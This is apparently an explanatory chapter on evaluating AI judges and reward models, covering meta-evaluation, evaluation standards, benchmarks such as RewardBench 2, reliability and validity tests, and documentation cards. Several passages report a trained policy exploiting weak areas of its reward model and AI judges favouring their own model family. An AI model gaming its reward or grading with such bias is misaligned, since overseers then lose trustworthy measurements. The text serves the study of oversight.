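A developer can hold out criteria and still train the policy for accuracy, which training would otherwise encourage less. For example, the developer can train with an AI judge that checks notice periods, then ask a lawyer to read summaries of leases that weren't used in training. Expense matters less for this later check than for training because the check is done less often. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, but they needed it only every 20 steps.

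Even those periodic checks can become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer scores 30 versions of a policy on the held-out criteria and keeps the best, she has selected for that score, so it will probably overstate how good the winner is. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to choose a stopping point without using the held-out criteria. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, and save the lawyer's leases for deciding whether to release the result.

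## Evaluating the evaluator

A lawyer who checks lease summaries before a release is an evaluator too, and she may be careless or know little about tenancy law. Professional evaluators expect someone to examine her work, just as they would the AI judge's. They call this *meta-evaluation*, the evaluation of an evaluation or evaluator. Scriven (2009), in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, traces the word to a report he wrote in the 1960s for the Urban Institute, which had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and found that it couldn't compare them.

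### An audit of human graders

*The Metaevaluation Imperative* (Stufflebeam, 2001) describes a grading system that closely resembles an AI judge. Teach for America, which trains graduates without teaching degrees to work in inner-city schools, graded its trainees' portfolios to decide whom to recommend for certification. Two assessors scored each portfolio against rubrics, and a third resolved large disagreements. In 1995 the organisation hired Stufflebeam and two colleagues to evaluate this system.

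They analysed how consistently the assessors graded, watched the assessors' training, read portfolios, interviewed participants and checked the system against 21 professional standards. They judged the grading creditable and legally sound, but found that the assessors' training was hurried, that the assessment of trainees' effect on pupils' learning needed strengthening, and that the system should match assessors better to the subjects and age groups they graded. Agreement figures alone would not have revealed these problems, since two assessors who don't know a subject can still agree.

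Scriven advises meta-evaluators to "check the pulse before trimming the nails", because someone who works through a report line by line can miss that the evaluators assessed the wrong thing. A developer could spend weeks measuring how the order of two lease summaries affects an AI judge without noticing that the judge never receives the lease and so can't check the summaries against it.

The meta-evaluator presumably needs evaluating as well. Scriven replies that the series soon ends because each round costs much less than the last. A $100,000 program might get a $10,000 evaluation, a $1,000 meta-evaluation, and a check of that for the price of a dinner. An AI judge could score 100,000 summaries, a lawyer could recheck 300 of them, and a second lawyer could recheck 20 of those. This answers the worry about cost, but extra rounds won't help if everyone involved is impressed by polished writing,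 so at least one round has to use a different kind of evidence.

### The Program Evaluation Standards

Meta-evaluators need criteria too. In the early 1970s they had none that the profession agreed on, and several evaluators had drawn heavy criticism for their work, according to EdTech Books' *Evaluation Standards and Meta-evaluation*. Professional associations responded in 1975 by forming the Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation (JCSEE). The third edition of JCSEE's *Program Evaluation Standards* contains 30 standards in five groups. The committee wrote them for programs, but they translate fairly easily into questions about an AI judge:

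- *Utility* means that an evaluation meets the needs of the people who use it or have a stake in it. A judge that gives a lease summary 6 out of 10 doesn't tell the developer what to fix. This group also requires evaluators to state the values behind their judgements, such as how much accuracy matters compared with polish.
- *Feasibility* covers practical procedures and efficient use of resources. AI judges do well here, since low cost is one of the main reasons developers use them.
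- *Propriety* covers fairness, legality, disclosure of limitations and conflicts of interest. A meta-evaluator might ask whether the judge marks down summaries in simple English, and whether the company that built the judge also built the model it scores.
- *Accuracy* requires valid information, reliable procedures and a documented line of reasoning from evidence to conclusion. A reward model supplies no reasoning at all.
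- *Accountability* requires evaluators to document their work, examine it themselves and encourage outsiders to examine it. For an AI judge, that means publishing enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

Published tests of AI judges mostly concern the accuracy group, and within it the standards on valid and reliable information.

### Benchmarks for reward models and judges

The usual test gives a judge several answers to a prompt and counts how often it picks the one labeled best. The meaning of the result depends on where the labels came from.

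Malik and colleagues based RewardBench 2 mostly on correctness because they considered human preferences too subjective. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those. A program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". For maths, the researchers used majority voting to find likely right and wrong answers, then verified every item by hand. For factual accuracy, two language models judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed.

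One part of the benchmark contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than any gap among the right ones. This tests for arbitrary preferences among right answers, which questions with only one right answer can't reveal.

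JudgeBench, a 2024 test of AI judges, also uses correctness as its standard. It pairs a right answer with a wrong one for difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of label. One part of the benchmark contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests that can be marked by a program or with an answer key, and 32 answers to each prompt.

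Their results include a simple verbosity baseline, which agreed with 59.8% of the human votes on hard prompts, more than five of the trained reward models did. The best entry, a panel of AI judges, agreed with 68.6%. On the questions with checkable answers, the verbosity baseline averaged only 46%, while every reward model and judge averaged at least 56%. A system can therefore agree with people fairly often by responding to length alone.

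### Labels that share the judge's faults

When a benchmark's labels are human choices, a high score is evidence only that the reward model predicts those choices. The benchmark scores the annotators' choices as correct, so a reward model loses a point for catching an error they missed, such as the wrong notice period in Answer A.

Stufflebeam faced a similar problem when he evaluated the US Marine Corps' system for rating its personnel. The panels that oversaw his work were full of high-ranking officers who had all been promoted under that system. He had to press them to let his team carry out surveys and site visits away from headquarters.

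Correctness labels avoid this problem when a question has a checkable answer. They don't fully avoid it when language models supply the labels, as in the factual part of RewardBench 2, because an AI judge gets credit for sharing those models' mistakes. (Malik and colleagues spot-checked the labels.)

Even when labels are correct, a predictor can often guess them without assessing the quality of the responses. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, matched 62.4% of the labels on pairs from RewardBench 2 and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Random guessing would match 50%.

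It is hard to stop surface features from predicting a benchmark's correct answers. The original RewardBench tried to keep reward models from succeeding by favouring long answers, but it overcorrected, and a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. The lowest figure was 54.7%, for RM-Bench, which presents its answers in three styles. A developer who reports that a judge scored 70% on one of these benchmarks should also report the score that surface features alone would give.

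### From a benchmark score to a trained model

Frick and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts what happens in training. They had each of nine reward models pick its preferred answers to 8,000 prompts, and used each set of choices to train a separate copy of the same small language model. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

Accuracy on human votes predicted the policies' results better than accuracy on checkable questions. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model mainly on its weakest categories, such as maths or coding. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training, so strength elsewhere doesn't make up for it. A reward model's accuracy at ranking whole models had almost no correlation with the results, so a judge that works well for a leaderboard may not be suitable for training.

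The 0.80 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was the highest of many the researchers calculated, and with nine reward models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. Four of the nine trained policies also scored slightly below the untrained model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

The test is also circular, because the researchers used human votes to measure the outcome. It shows that a reward model that predicts votes helps a policy win votes. When the researchers adjusted the results for style, the correlations with the human-vote benchmark fell slightly, but the correlations with the checkable questions didn't change.

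Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling but predict results in reinforcement learning less reliably. They found that a policy can turn out much worse if its reward model comes from a different lineage of base models from the policy's, even if the reward model scores well on the benchmark. In the EvoLM experiment described earlier, the reward source that was most accurate on RewardBench 2 produced the worst policy.

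### Reliable judges that miss the point

A judge is *reliable* if it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, and *valid* if its verdict reflects what it is supposed to reflect. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. In measurement theory, validity also depends on how people use a score. The same judge might be valid for comparing the tone of two lease summaries but not for deciding whether a tenant can rely on them.

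Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured reliability by asking two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. There were 29 pairs, on tasks such as writing, coding and ethics. The *flip rate* is the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs giving the most common verdict) / (all runs)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The judges were consistent on many pairs and very inconsistent on some, with a flip rate of 56% on one pair. The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If a judge chooses A in 86% of runs and B in 14%, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%, of the time.

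Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so these figures don't describe AI judges in general, and switching between two equally good answers isn't a serious mistake. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some flips may reflect a preference for the first or second position. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero cut the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

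Repeating the comparison makes the verdict more consistent. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable pairs, though, even 50 runs weren't enough. Yagubyan calls single-run verdicts that differ from the majority "incorrect", but the majority verdict may be wrong.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tests validity more directly. The researchers edited scientific sentences and asked seven AI judges whether each sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Some edits changed only the format, word order or formality. Others made the claim broader or more forceful, for example by changing "some" to "all" or removing "may". Three people checked the edits without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers kept 96 edits that left the claim unchanged and 246 that changed it.

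On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They changed it for 38.3% of the edits that broadened a claim and 26.2% of those that made a claim more forceful. The rate was lowest, at 21.0%, for edits that removed a hedge. In a lease summary, such an edit could change "the landlord may keep part of the deposit" to "the landlord will keep part of the deposit".

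The size of the gap depends partly on where the researchers set the cut-off for each judge's graded score. They chose it so that at least 90% of harmless edits would leave the verdict unchanged. A looser cut-off would have caught more real changes but produced more false alarms. All seven judges were also small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most real changes, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout caught the fewest, at 9.3%. But a test that used only the harmless edits would have rated Llama 4 Scout higher, because it ignored 97.9% of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored 91.7%.

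### The AI Security Institute's framework

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has proposed a way to check a judge while using it. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* recommends *generalised linear models*, which predict a result from a weighted sum of the factors that might affect it. Suppose a lawyer and an AI judge each pass or fail lease summaries written by an old policy and a new one. A suitable model would be:

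log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁(AI judge) + β₂(new policy) + β₃(AI judge × new policy)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. β₁ is how much more leniently the AI judge scores the old policy's summaries than the lawyer does. β₂ is how much the new policy has improved according to the lawyer, and β₃ is how much improvement the AI judge reports beyond that.

If β₂ is 0.5 and β₃ is 0.8, the new policy multiplies the odds of a pass by e^0.5, or about 1.6, when the lawyer grades, and by e^1.3, or about 3.7, when the AI judge grades. Both sets of grades show an improvement, but the AI judge's grades exaggerate it.

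AISI uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each β. This helps when the lawyer has had time to grade only 50 summaries. Other versions handle grades on a scale or counts of mistakes. The method measures how graders differ, but it can't show which of them is right. If the lawyer also overlooks wrong notice periods in polished summaries, β₁ and β₃ could both be close to zero.

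### Judges that score their relatives

AISI also notes that some studies have found that AI judges give higher grades to outputs from models in their own family. Yagubyan's data may contain an example. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A in 21 of the 29 pairs, and it had written answer A in all 29. Yagubyan treats the result mainly as a bias towards the first position but acknowledges that the model's preference for its own answers could partly explain it.

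A judge's high score for a related model may reflect a better answer rather than bias. To tell which, a developer needs to compare the judge's scores with those of graders outside the model family. β₃ in the statistical model above provides this comparison if the new policy is related to the judge and the old one isn't.

The American Evaluation Association's *Guiding Principles For Evaluators*, updated in 2025, require evaluators to disclose actual, perceived and potential conflicts of interest before they accept a commission, even without proof of bias. Evaluators must then manage those conflicts, and they must also disclose who is paying. JCSEE has a similar standard. A developer could follow these rules by stating, next to each result, whether the judge and the model it scored come from the same family.

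Scriven would choose a "smart enemy" or a tough rival as a meta-evaluator, perhaps the runner-up for the contract. A rival is keener to find fault, less likely to be swayed by a modest fee, and more likely to start from different assumptions. Only the last reason applies to an AI judge, which is not paid and holds no grudge. Even that reason is weaker for AI judges from rival companies than for rival human evaluators, because those judges often make the same mistakes.

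The developer has a stronger motive to favour its new model than any the judge might have. In Yagubyan's study, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges disagreed on 7 of the 29 pairs. A company that tries several judges and prompts can therefore report whichever combination favours its model. Using outside evaluators, or committing to a judge and prompt in advance, would limit this selective reporting.

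Malik and colleagues found that reward models work better when they share a lineage with the policy, so independence has a drawback in training. This drawback doesn't apply to the release decision, which should use a different judge anyway.

### Documentation with LLJ Cards

*LLJ Cards*, from September 2026, gives developers and researchers 45 questions for documenting an AI judge. The questions are split across five cards, which cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. Some are routine, such as which version of the model the judge uses. Others are close to those a professional meta-evaluator would ask, such as who the audience is, whether the thing should be evaluated at all, and what harm a wrong result could do.

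Of Fournier's four steps, the cards cover criteria best. A developer has to say what the criteria are, how they were chosen and validated, what they miss and whose values they reflect.

The cards also cover measurement thoroughly, with questions about whether the developer has tested the judge for validity and reliability, whether the test set included hard cases, and whether the report includes results other than averages. They recommend thinking about unacceptable behaviour, which people often find easier to describe than good behaviour.

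Two questions are about synthesis, one on how the developer computes the final score and one on why they report the results that way. The explanation is mostly about turning a model's raw output into a usable number. A developer could answer both questions by saying the score is a weighted average, without explaining why good headings should make up for a wrong notice period.

None of the 45 questions covers the standard of performance that summaries must meet. One is about what desirable behaviour looks like, but not how much of it is enough. Another is about when the developer stopped refining the judge, and the guidance covers what counts as "good enough", but only for the judge. A developer could therefore answer every question without saying whether a summary with one wrong date is acceptable.

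A developer can also answer all of these questions without changing anything. Watts, Castillo and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Program Evaluation Standards in Evaluation Scholarship and Practice* that the standards have been available for more than four decades, yet researchers have collected little evidence of how much they have influenced the field.
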